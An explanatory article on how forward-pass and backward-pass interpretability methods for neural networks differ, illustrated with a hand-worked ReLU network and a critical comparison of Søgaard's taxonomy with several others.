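# Forward-pass and backward-pass explanations of neural networks

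## What a forward pass and a backward pass compute

Some methods for explaining a neural network use the values it computes in the forward pass, from input to output. Others use a signal computed in the backward pass, from the output back towards the input, which is normally used to train the network. Does this choice affect what an explanation means or how far one can trust it?

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*, arranged in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Each position in these lists is a *unit*, and its value for a given input is its *activation*. The last layer produces the *output scores*, one for each class in an image classifier or one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language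 model's vocabulary.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the computation in terms still used today. The *forward pass* computes the values of all units in a layer at once, one layer after another from the bottom up. The *backward pass* carries derivatives from the top layer down. The 1986 paper made the procedure famous, but *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) mentions a published description from 1970 and several independent reinventions.

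### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output score:

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = 3h₁ + 2h₂

The weights into the first hidden unit are 1 and −1, those into the second are 1 and 1, and the output weights are 3 and 2. The −4 is a *bias*, a constant that shifts a sum, and is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and turns everything else into 0. Rumelhart and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The network needs some nonlinear function because two layers of weighted sums alone would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

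The forward pass for the input x = (2, 1) starts by computing z₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and z₂ = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and replaces the −1 with 0, so h = (1, 0), and the output is y = 3·1 + 2·0 = 3.

If x₁ increases from 2 to 2.1, the score y rises by 0.3, to 3.3. The ratio of the change in score to the change in input is 3. In the limit of a very small change, this ratio is the *derivative* of y with respect to x₁, written dy/dx₁. *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides by Covert and Lee (2022), describes it as sensitivity to a small perturbation. A *gradient* is the list of derivatives of one number with respect to many others.

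One could find the whole gradient by changing each input in turn, which takes an extra forward pass per input. This is practical with two inputs but slow with many. Baydin and colleagues timed the approach on a physics formula with 50 variables, and it took about 29 times as long as computing the formula, whereas a forward pass followed by a backward pass took about twice as long. Training a network with millions of weights is possible only because of this difference.

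The backward pass saves the work by using the *chain rule* of calculus. If a quantity affects the output only through one intermediate quantity, the output's derivative with respect to the first quantity is the intermediate quantity's derivative with respect to the first, multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to the intermediate quantity. If the first quantity affects the output by several routes, the derivative is the sum of the products for each route.

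The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1. Since y = 3h₁ + 2h₂, the derivatives with respect to the two hidden activations are the output weights, 3 and 2. Each derivative is then multiplied by the slope of the ReLU. Where z is positive, ReLU copies its input, so its slope is 1 and the derivative passes through unchanged. Where z is negative, ReLU is flat, so its slope is 0 and the derivative becomes 0. This multiplier is called the *ReLU gate*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write it as an indicator that equals 1 if the ReLU's input on the forward pass was above 0, and 0 otherwise. This convention sets the gate to 0 at z = 0, where ReLU has a corner and no single slope. In the worked network the first gate is 1 and the second is 0, so dy/dz₁ = 3 and dy/dz₂ = 0.

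The input x₁ feeds into both z₁ and z₂ with weight 1, so dy/dx₁ = 3·1 + 0·1 = 3, which is consistent with the earlier small change. The input x₂ feeds into z₁ with weight −1 and into z₂ with weight 1, so dy/dx₂ = 3·(−1) + 0·1 = −3. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is therefore (3, −3).

| Quantity | Value on the forward pass | Derivative of y with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 3 |
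| x₂ | 1 | −3 |
| z₁ | 1 | 3 |
| z₂ | −1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 1 | 3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| y | 3 | 1 |

The forward pass fills the middle column from the top down, and the backward pass fills the right-hand column from the bottom up.

The two rows for the second hidden unit are consistent, even though their gradients differ. Setting h₂ to 0.1 by hand would raise y by 0.2, which matches the gradient of 2 in the row for h₂. A small change to z₂ leaves it negative, so ReLU still returns 0 and y does not change. "The gradient at a hidden unit" is therefore an incomplete description unless we specify whether it is taken before or after the nonlinear function.

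These numbers are all slopes at one point, and they hold only near it. If the gradient stayed constant, raising x₁ from 2 to 4 would add 6 to the score and bring it to 9. But at x₁ = 4, z is (3, 1), so the second unit is on and y = 3·3 + 2·1 = 11. The prediction from the gradient is exact up to x₁ = 3, where the second unit switches on, and too low beyond that.

### Differentiating by an input, an activation or a weight

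The calculation above ended at the input, but y also has a derivative with respect to everything else used to compute it, including the weights. The derivative for a weight is its input multiplied by the derivative of y with respect to the sum that the weight feeds into. The weights into z₁ have inputs 2 and 1, and dy/dz₁ is 3, so their derivatives are 6 and 3. The weights into z₂ both have derivative 0, because the closed gate above them makes dy/dz₂ equal 0. The output weights have inputs h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so their derivatives are 1 and 0.

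A derivative can be taken with respect to a network's input, an activation or a weight, and each measures the effect of a different change. The derivative with respect to the input measures the effect of changing the input slightly while the weights stay fixed. The derivative with respect to an activation measures the effect of changing a value in the middle of the run while the input and weights stay fixed, whether or not any real input would have produced the new value. The derivative with respect to a weight measures the effect of changing the network itself while the input stays fixed.

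Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. Most explanations that use gradients use those with respect to inputs or activations, though some use the weight gradients, and these belong with the methods that use the training signal. Simonyan and colleagues describe their procedure for generating an image that represents a class as similar to training, except that they keep the trained weights fixed and adjust the image. Switching from weight gradients to input gradients takes very little extra computation. As Baydin and colleagues point out, the backward pass that computes the weight gradients can also compute the input gradient.

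Covert and Lee note that a derivative makes sense only for a quantity that can vary continuously. A token of text cannot, since there is no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". However, a language model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and those numbers can vary continuously. The "input gradient" of a language model is therefore a gradient with respect to embeddings, and the small changes it describes usually lead to points that match no token.

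### Differentiating a score or a loss

The derivatives so far have been of the output score y. Training instead uses derivatives of the *loss*, a single number that measures how far the output is from the one the trainer wanted. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over output units and training cases. Suppose the desired output for the input (2, 1) is 5. The loss is then ½·(3 − 5)² = 2, and its derivative with respect to y is 3 − 5 = −2. By the chain rule, every derivative in the table is multiplied by −2, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to z are (−6, 0), and those with respect to the input are (−6, 6).

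Training then changes each weight by a small amount in the direction opposite to its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, and leaving the biases alone, the weights into the first hidden unit go from (1, −1) to (1.12, −0.94), the first output weight goes from 3 to 3.02, and the other weights don't change. The same input now gives a score of about 3.93, a little under half the way from 3 to the desired 5. Real training takes many such steps over many examples. One network in the 1986 paper, which learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, needed 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs.

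The choice between score and loss matters for explanation. If the desired output were 1, the loss gradient with respect to the input would be (6, −6), with both signs flipped. If it were 3, the network's output would already be correct, so the derivative of the loss would be 0 at the output and everywhere below it, giving an input gradient of (0, 0). The gradient of the score is (3, −3) whatever the desired output. The loss gradient depends on a label from outside the network, and it is zero when the output matches that label, which is often when someone wants a prediction explained.

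In a classifier or language model, which has many scores, a loss gradient also differs from a score gradient in that it combines the gradients of all the scores instead of concerning just one. The scores are usually turned into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a study of language-model gradients, shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus 1 for the correct token, and the token's probability for every other token. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7, the backward pass starts with −0.3 for that token and positive numbers adding up to 0.3 across the rest of the vocabulary.

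Simonyan and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they searched for an image that would make a network favour a given class. They maximised the class's raw score rather than its softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.88. Lowering the second score to 0 raises that probability to about 0.95. They also tried maximising the probability, and found the resulting images less visually prominent.

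The backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer's output, working from the last layer to the first. This derivative is called the *error signal*. Katz and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the "hidden state of the backward pass", the counterpart of the activations in the forward pass. The gradient for a layer's weights consists of the products of every entry in the layer's input with every entry in the error signal at its output. In the worked network, with 5 as the desired output, the first layer's input is (2, 1) and the error signal at z is (−6, 0). The products are −12 and −6 for the weights into z₁ and two zeros for those into z₂. The training step above used these values.

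### What the backward pass takes from the forward pass

The weights of the small network alone don't determine the gradient of y with respect to x, because the gradient also depends on which gates are open. When only the first gate is open, the gradient is (3, −3). When only the second is open, as for the input (2, 3), it is (2, 2). When both are open, as at (4, 1), it is (5, −1), and when both are shut, as at (1, 2), it is (0, 0). Only a forward pass on a particular input can determine which case applies.

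Other nonlinear functions create the same dependence. The slope of the S-shaped curve used in 1986 is the unit's activation times one minus that activation, so the backward pass needs the activation's value, not just whether the unit was on. Rumelhart and colleagues state this requirement explicitly for units in intermediate layers. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states more generally that the forward pass determines the point at which the gradients are then evaluated. A network with no nonlinear function would be a partial exception. Its input gradient depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, but its weight gradients would still contain the forward values.

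The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so software keeps them in memory until the backward pass has used them. *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines the forward pass as including both calculation and storage. It lists the stored values as one reason training needs so much more memory than prediction. The amount stored grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers and the number of examples in a batch. An explanation that needs a gradient also requires this storage, even if no weight changes.

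Within a single run, a forward pass needs an input and weights but no derivatives, so it does not depend on a backward pass. Forward-mode differentiation computes derivatives alongside the activations, but prediction does not require them. The weights of a trained network, however, were learned using earlier backward passes. A method that uses only activations therefore needs no backward pass, while one that uses gradients needs both passes. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) includes this asymmetry in its formal definitions, where the backward function takes the output of the forward function as one of its inputs.

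## Søgaard's classification into forward and backward methods

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, based a formal classification of explanation methods on the difference between the two passes. He first published it in *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 book on methods for language models, and then gave stricter definitions in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, a short 2022 workshop paper. Chrysostomou (2022), Zhang (2023) and Yatsko (2024) each reviewed the book chapter by chapter, in pieces that share its title.

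### Faults in ten earlier taxonomies

Søgaard argues that a good taxonomy raises questions that a plain list of methods would not. If every method in one class has a property that no method in another class has, researchers can ask whether the property is impossible in the second class or whether nobody has built a method there that has it yet. A taxonomy can also expose duplicates. Chrysostomou mentions a case from the book in which two methods for interpreting a network's internal values, developed at about the same time, turn out to be the same method.

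These benefits depend on placing each method consistently. Søgaard examined ten recent taxonomies and judged each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Das and colleagues (2020), for example, separate gradient-based methods from perturbation-based ones, which alter the input and measure the change in output. They also separate *intrinsic* methods, where the model produces an explanation along with its answer, from *post-hoc* methods, which derive one afterwards. Every gradient-based method in their survey is post-hoc, so the post-hoc label adds no information about these methods.

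Atanasova and colleagues (2020) divide methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based. Attention roll-out fits none of these classes. It combines *attention weights* across the layers of a transformer, the standard kind of language model. These weights set how much of each token's information the model mixes into the representations of other tokens. Kotonya and Toni (2020) divide methods into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. A method that extracts rules from attention weights belongs in two of their classes, because "attention-based" describes the part of the model under study and "rule discovery" describes the form of the explanation.

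In Søgaard's view, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) has a similar problem. One of its dimensions has four values: examples, attribution, hidden semantics and rules. Hidden semantics, meaning what the units inside a network represent, is something to explain, while a rule is a format for an explanation. According to Zhang, the book calls this confusion the "method-form fallacy". The same method can often present its results as numbers, a picture or a rule, so the format doesn't reliably show which method was used.

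Søgaard also rejects the division into intrinsic and post-hoc methods, which most of the ten taxonomies use. "Post-hoc" means after the prediction for a method that explains one prediction, but after the model's training for a method that trains something new to study the model. The boundary is a matter of degree, too. If researchers train a small diagnostic classifier alongside the last round of the model's own training, neither label clearly applies.

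The surveys are also inconsistent with each other. Six methods appear in more than one of them: DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, influence functions and concept activation. Søgaard found that the surveys classified four of the six differently. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) also found competing approaches to classification.

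Some of these complaints are stronger than others. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, running the network on each altered copy and fitting a simple model to the results. The surveys disagree about it only in that most call it local, while Das and colleagues call it both local and global. Another complaint is that the line between methods for specific models and methods for any model will move as new models appear, but this doesn't show that anyone drew the line inconsistently. Mixing model parts with explanation formats is a more serious fault, and a taxonomy based only on what a method computes would avoid it.

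### Forward, backward and inductive functions

Søgaard treats an explanation method as a function that takes a model w and a sample of inputs, and builds it from three kinds of simpler function.

A *forward function* runs the model on each input and returns the values at every layer. It may first alter the input, for instance by deleting part of it. In the small network from the previous section, the input (2, 1) gives a score of 3. Replacing x₂ with 0 and running the network again gives 6, so x₂ = 1 gives a score 3 lower than x₂ = 0. This explanation uses only two forward functions.

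A *backward function* takes the output of a forward function and carries gradients, relevance scores or similar quantities back through the network. Søgaard writes the network with its connections reversed as w⁻¹ and calls it the "inverse model". It is not an inverse in the mathematical sense, because the score does not determine the input. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 0), for example, both give a score of 3.

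An *inductive function* fits a new set of parameters v by minimising an objective that involves the model and the sample. One example is a *probing classifier*, a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. If wᵢ(x) is the activation of layer i on input x, and r(x) is the correct label, the objective is the loss ℓ(v(wᵢ(x)), r(x)). Another example is linear approximation, where v is a linear function trained to reproduce the model's output w(x), with the objective ℓ(v(x), w(x)).

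A method is *global* if it includes at least one inductive function, and *local* otherwise. It is *backward* if it contains backward functions, and *forward* otherwise.

Most authors call an explanation local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the model's behaviour in general. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* describes a gradual transition between the two, with semi-local methods in between. Søgaard instead draws a sharp line, calling a method global if it fits anything to a sample and local otherwise. Concept activation is therefore global, because it learns a direction in a layer's activations from examples of a concept, even though it can then score a single input. Challenge datasets, which are collections of specially written test cases, are local because they fit no parameters and need not be representative. Søgaard's criterion makes methods easier to classify,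 but it doesn't measure how much of the input space an explanation covers, which is what the survey's distinction was about.

The paper's new test also conflicts with Søgaard's classification of LIME as local. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs, which looks just like his own example of an inductive function, so by the paper's wording it should be global. The book's test handles this case better. As Zhang quotes it, a method is global if its explanations rely on a sample of representative instances. Yatsko explains that LIME trains on altered copies of a single example, not on a random sample, so it is local by that standard.

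### Four cells, or eight

The two questions divide the methods into four cells. Søgaard's *local backward* cell contains gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition pass shares of the output score back through the layers, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, a reference value that represents a feature's absence.

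The *local forward* cell contains attention weights, attention roll-out and the related attention flow, time step dynamics, local uptraining and influence functions. Time step dynamics follows the state of a *recurrent* network, which reads a text one word at a time. Local uptraining methods include LIME, and influence functions estimate how much a training example affected the model.

The *global forward* cell contains weight pruning, correlation of representations, clustering, probing classifiers and uptraining. Pruning removes weights to leave a simpler network. Correlation of representations compares two sets of vectors that networks produce for the same inputs, and clustering groups such vectors. Uptraining trains a simple model on the outputs of a complex one.

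The *global backward* cell contains dynamic sparse training, which prunes a network while training it; binary networks, whose weights can take only two values; sparse coding, which represents each input by a small number of active units; concept activation; and pruning that uses gradients to choose which weights to remove. Several of these methods produce a new, simpler model instead of explaining the original. Zhang notes that they rely on the assumption that sparse models are easier to interpret.

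Probing classifiers are forward in this scheme even though researchers usually train them with gradients. A method counts as backward only if it requires a backward pass through the model under study, and training a probe requires only a backward pass through the probe. Dynamic sparse training is backward because it sends gradients through the model itself.

The book divides forward methods further by what they read. *Intermediate representations* are values inside the network, *continuous outputs* are the vectors a network produces to encode a text, and *discrete outputs* are final answers such as labels. Splitting each of these into local and global gives six forward classes, and the two backward classes bring the total to eight. Zhang counts 32 kinds of method across them. The chapter summaries by Zhang and Yatsko give the following arrangement:

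| What the method reads | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Plain gradients, guided back-propagation, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Post-hoc unstructured pruning, lottery tickets, dynamic sparse training, binary networks and sparse coding |
| Forward pass: intermediate representations | Gates, attention, attention roll-out and flow, layer-wise attention tracing, attention decoding | Gate pruning, attention head pruning |
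| Forward pass: continuous output | Word association norms, word analogies, time step dynamics | Correlation of representations, clustering, probing classifiers, concept activation, influential examples |
| Forward pass: discrete output | Challenge datasets, local uptraining, influential examples | Uptraining, meta-analysis, downstream evaluation |

Gates control how much information a recurrent network keeps from one word to the next. An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer uses in parallel. The lottery-ticket method prunes a network and retrains what remains. Meta-analysis fits a regression to predict how well a model will do on different datasets.

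The finer division is less clear-cut than the four cells. The book places probing under continuous output, but the paper's formula applies the probe to the activations of any layer i, which are intermediate representations. One could defend the book's placement by treating a layer's activations as the output of the network below it, but then every intermediate representation would count as output.

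The book and the paper also classify two methods differently. The book lists post-hoc pruning as a backward method, whereas Søgaard's paper splits pruning between the forward and backward cells. The split makes sense because, as Yatsko reports, some pruning methods choose weights by their size and others by their gradients. The book classifies concept activation as forward. The paper's summary of its four cells lists it as backward, but a footnote lists it as forward.

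### Six observations about the classes

Søgaard's strongest argument for the taxonomy is that it supports general statements about whole classes, including methods that nobody has invented yet. According to Yatsko, the book offers eleven. The paper has six:

- **3.1.** Local backward methods are always attribution methods.
- **3.2.** Only global methods can be unfaithful.
- **3.3.** Global methods can at best be ε-faithful, and only on inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample.
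- **3.4.** Only forward methods are used for local layer-wise analysis, which examines differences between layers on individual inputs.
- **3.5.** No method in one of the four cells can be equivalent to a method in another.
- **3.6.** Local methods can always characterise a model globally, given a suitable sample.

Søgaard argues for 3.1 by elimination. A local method doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to explain a prediction in terms of inputs or outputs. A backward pass doesn't produce a distribution over outputs, so a local backward method has to score the inputs. Søgaard calls this observation empirical and says it follows "naturally, but not necessarily" from the direction of the backward pass. He is right not to claim more, since the backward pass through the small network produced derivatives at the hidden units before it reached the inputs.

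Observation 3.4 builds on 3.1. If local backward methods score only inputs, they give no information about differences between layers. Søgaard therefore calls 3.4 empirical too.

He derives 3.2 and 3.3 from a narrower definition of faithfulness than the usual one. He calls a method faithful if its inductive functions fit their targets with zero loss. A local method has no inductive functions, so it cannot have a poor fit. It reads off its quantities, though people can misinterpret them. For example, the gradient (3, −3) from the small network gives the exact slopes at (2, 1), but a reader might mistakenly use it to predict the effect of large changes. Under a broader definition, based on how well the explanation matches what the network computes, that reader's explanation would be unfaithful.

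A global method does fit something, so standard learning theory applies to it. The ε in 3.3 is the expected loss of the fit. If the explanation is a simpler model w′ that imitates w, then ε is the average of ℓ(w(x), w′(x)) over inputs from the relevant distribution. If that average is 0.1, w′ is 0.1-faithful on inputs from this distribution, but there is no guarantee for inputs from a different one.

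According to Søgaard, Observation 3.5 follows from the definitions. The three kinds of function are disjoint, and no method can be both local and global or both forward and backward. He expects this to help researchers look for equivalent methods, since they would only need to compare methods in the same cell. The definitions guarantee that each method belongs to one cell, but showing that two different procedures never return the same numbers would require a further argument.

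Søgaard's argument for 3.6 is that any method that produces a quantity for one example can produce it for every example in a corpus, and the results can then be averaged. The LIME paper had already described how to do this with its own method, and he considers the extension to other local methods obvious. The reverse does not hold in his scheme, because a global method needs a sample to explain anything.

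### "Solely" and "contains"

All of these observations depend on which methods count as backward, and the book and the paper define the term differently. As Zhang and Yatsko both report, the book calls a method backward if it relies "solely" on quantities from one or more backward passes, and calls any other method forward if it relies on quantities from forward passes. In the paper, Søgaard requires only that a backward method "contains" backward functions. Chrysostomou describes the book's distinction in terms closer to the paper's, saying that some methods require a backward pass and others only a forward pass.

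*Gradient times input*, which multiplies each input's derivative by the input's value, gets different classifications from the two tests. For the small network at (2, 1), it turns the gradient (3, −3) into the scores (6, −3). It is backward by the paper's test because it contains a backward function. But it does not rely solely on a backward pass, because it also uses the input values 2 and 1. By the book's test, it is therefore forward if input values count as forward-pass quantities, and unclassified if they don't.

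"Contains" fits the methods that Søgaard calls backward much better than "solely", for which it is hard to find a reading that works. Taken strictly, "solely" would exclude even a plain gradient, since every backward pass through a nonlinear network depends on values from the forward pass. A looser reading considers only the quantities a method combines in its last step. Plain gradients then qualify, but integrated gradients, which the book lists as backward, do not, because that method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a software package for such methods, says that they need one regular forward pass followed by a modified backward pass.

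Influence functions are a harder case, because neither wording supports where Søgaard puts them. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) give the formula for the effect on a model's trained weights θ̂ of giving a training example x slightly more importance:

−H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ̂)

Here ∇L(x, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the weights, and H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. The formula contains a backward-pass quantity. It also satisfies the generous reading of "solely", since a second derivative is the derivative of a gradient and so every term is a derivative. But Søgaard lists influence functions as local forward methods, and both of the book's sections on influential examples are in the forward classes.

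The reason may be in his footnotes, where he groups influence functions with LIME among methods that use a model's discrete output or approximate its output distribution. This grouping describes what the explanation is about, not which passes the method needs. It comes close to the confusion of method and form that he criticised in other taxonomies.

Classifications of this kind often depend on the version of a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a later taxonomy, acknowledges that its entries for LRP, DeepLIFT and the family that includes Grad-CAM depend on which variant and implementation one treats as standard. Different versions can't explain the placement of influence functions, because Søgaard and the Cambridge slides both cite Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) for them.

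The following table applies both tests, using the generous reading of "solely":

| Method | "Solely" (book) | "Contains" (paper) | Søgaard's placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Backward | Backward | Backward |
| Gradient times input | Forward or unclassified | Backward | No separate entry in the paper |
| Integrated gradients | Forward or unclassified | Backward | Backward |
| Concept activation | Forward | Backward | Forward in the book, both in the paper |
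| Influence functions | Backward | Backward | Forward |
| Pruning by weight size | Unclassified | Forward | Backward in the book, forward in the paper |

The two tests classify concept activation differently because it uses activations to learn a direction and a gradient to measure how sensitive the output is to that direction. Pruning by weight size uses neither pass, because the weights can be read directly. It therefore has no class under the book's definition but is forward by default under the paper's.

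The paper's test is therefore the better one, and it can keep most of the taxonomy intact if influence functions move to the backward side. This move creates a problem for observation 3.1, because the local backward cell would then contain a method that scores training examples rather than input features. The test also makes the two categories asymmetric, because a backward pass needs a forward pass first. A "backward" method therefore uses both passes, and any other method counts as "forward". Zhang calls the taxonomy "clear-cut, consistent and inclusive", and none of the three reviewers mentions the mismatch between the definition and the methods listed under it. Yatsko's main criticism is that the book never defines explainable natural language processing.

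### Training signals and class scores

Søgaard also describes backward methods in terms narrower than either test. He writes that local backward methods explain individual predictions using "what is normally used as training signals", typically derivatives of the loss. On this account, forward explanations relate representations to one another, and backward explanations concern training dynamics.

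This is true of influence functions, which he calls forward, and of gradient-based pruning. But most *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input with the largest derivatives, differentiate the score of one class, not the loss. Zhang likewise describes the book's gradient methods as gradients of the model's prediction with respect to its inputs, with the weights fixed. A saliency map based on the loss would have been blank for the small network whenever its output was already correct.

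LRP is even further from training. As Zhang explains, it propagates relevance scores instead of gradients, and ordinary training doesn't use those scores to update a network's weights. Søgaard's formal definition allows for this because it covers gradients, relevance scores and similar quantities. Like training, saliency maps and LRP send a signal backward through the network, but neither needs a label or a change to the weights, and neither describes how the network learned.

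## Other places where the line has been drawn

Søgaard groups LRP with gradients because both send something backwards through the network, but other authors separate them because what they send differs. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tests nine methods for highlighting the parts of a time series, such as a sensor recording, that matter to a network's prediction. It divides such methods into three classes. *Gradient-based* methods pass derivatives of a class score back to the input. *Propagation-based* methods, such as LRP, also work back from the output but follow special rules for each type of layer. *Perturbation-based* methods, such as LIME, need only forward passes.

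Gradients and relevance scores are different quantities. In the small network from the first section, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −3), which adds up to 0. LRP's basic rule divides the output score of 3 between the inputs according to what each contributed on the forward pass. This gives relevance scores of (6, −3), which add up to 3.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, nevertheless treat LRP as a relative of the gradient methods. They acknowledge that LRP in its original form doesn't directly compute gradients, but note that one version of it is equivalent to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases. Gradient times input also gave (6, −3) for the small network. LRP therefore belongs in a class defined by the direction of the signal, but fits one defined by derivatives only in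 special cases.

Covert and Lee's slides use "propagation" more broadly, covering ordinary gradients under the title *Propagation-based explanations*. The counterpart is *removal-based* methods, which Zhang and colleagues give as another name for perturbation. The division into propagation and removal works for methods that score input features, but it has no class for probes or attention weights, because reading a value inside the network neither sends a score backwards nor removes anything. The gradient–perturbation division that Søgaard criticised has the same gap.

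### Top-down, bottom-up and in between

In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) add a third class, investigation of the representations in intermediate layers, to back-propagation from the top down and perturbation from the bottom up. The three classes cover methods that explain single predictions and work only on neural networks. They exclude methods that work on any model, such as LIME and *occlusion*, which covers part of the input and measures the change in output. They also exclude attention, which Du and colleagues call intrinsic because it is part of the model.

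They add the third class because they think the other two ignore intermediate layers that might contain useful information. One of their examples reconstructs an image from a higher layer's activations and also learns a mask that marks where the object is. Another follows the hidden state of a recurrent network and splits the network's prediction into a contribution from each word. They argue that explanations based on what these layers represent are less likely to depend on artefacts, meaning strange responses to inputs unlike anything in the training data.

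However, "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe how a method gets its information, while "intermediate" describes which part of the network it examines. A method can belong to this third class and to one of the first two, since a backward pass computes derivatives at every hidden layer on its way to the input.

The bottom-up class isn't purely forward either. Its main example is *mask learning*, which searches for the parts of an input that matter most by adjusting a mask over it with gradient descent, the same procedure as training. Du and colleagues estimate that each explanation takes hundreds of forward and backward operations. Mask learning is therefore a perturbation method in their scheme but a backward method by the test in Søgaard's paper. Du and colleagues also describe a faster variant in which a second network learns to predict the mask and, once trained, needs only one forward pass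 per explanation.

### A definition in category theory

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, use the words "forward" and "backward" themselves, but define them differently. They argue that existing taxonomies depend on their authors' preferences, and they look for a firmer basis in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes as arrows between types of object. In their notation, a model is an arrow from X × P to Y. It takes an input from X and parameters (weights and biases) from P, and returns a prediction in Y. An explainer is another arrow, which returns an explanation. They distinguish kinds of explainer by what they take as input, written X′:

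- A *forward-based* explainer has X′ = X″ × P. It takes the model's parameters, along with anything else it needs (X″).
- A *backward-based* explainer has X′ = X″ × h(P), where h(P) = ∂L/∂P. Instead of the parameters, it takes the gradient of the loss L with respect to them.

Both definitions apply only to models that learn by gradients. Søgaard's test classifies a method by the computations inside it, whereas this one classifies it by the data it is given. His backward class includes methods that use relevance scores or gradients with respect to anything, but theirs requires one particular gradient. His forward class contains every method that isn't backward, while theirs has its own condition, so a method can meet both of their conditions or neither.

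The definitions don't fit Barbiero and colleagues' examples. Their backward examples are Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps and *Grad-CAM*, which uses gradients to combine the activation maps of a late layer into a heat map. Neither uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. When the small network's output is already correct, h(P) contains only zeros but a saliency map of the score does not, so the map can't be derived from h(P). Influence functions, which they don't discuss in this context, fit the definition much better because their formula includes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

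Barbiero and colleagues define forward-based explainers too broadly. They define a *model-specific* explainer as one with X′ = Y × X × P, which takes the model's predictions, inputs and parameters. This is the forward-based definition with X″ = Y × X, so every model-specific explainer is also forward-based. They list saliency maps as model-specific, so these maps count as forward under the formula even though the list places them with backward methods. Their forward examples include Zeiler and Fergus's work introducing occlusion, which needs only the network's outputs and not its parameters. The notation is precise, but Søgaard's test is a better guide to which pass a method uses.

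Barbiero and colleagues' framework also suggests that direction has little effect on what an explanation can express. Grad-CAM and LIME both assign a relevance score to each feature. If they score the same number of features, one can rewrite a heat map as a list of feature scores and vice versa. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same expressive power, although the methods compute the scores differently and may produce different ones.

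### Sorting methods by what they credit

A more basic objection is that direction is the wrong property to start from. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper has also appeared as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, begin with what a method credits for the output. *Feature attribution* credits parts of the input, *data attribution* credits training examples, and *component attribution* credits parts of the network, such as units or attention heads. They find the same three techniques in each group:

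| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Gradient | Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

In the perturbation row, occlusion changes the input, leave-one-out retraining removes a training example, and activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. The methods in the bottom row use a simple additive model to predict the effects of such changes. LIME fits one to altered inputs, datamodels fit one to networks trained on different subsets of the data, and COAR fits one to networks with some components disabled.

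Zhang and colleagues argue that three research communities developed these methods separately and gave similar ideas different names. Putting the methods together also exposes gaps. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to study input features and training data, but the paper's full table lists no such method for components.

The gradient row shows that methods with the same direction can estimate different things. A plain gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input, influence functions estimate the effect of giving a training example more weight, and attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation. All three are backward by the test in Søgaard's paper.

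The perturbation row is not limited to forward methods either. Leave-one-out retraining compares the outputs of trained networks, which takes only forward passes. But it also trains a new network for each example removed, and this normally takes a great many backward passes.

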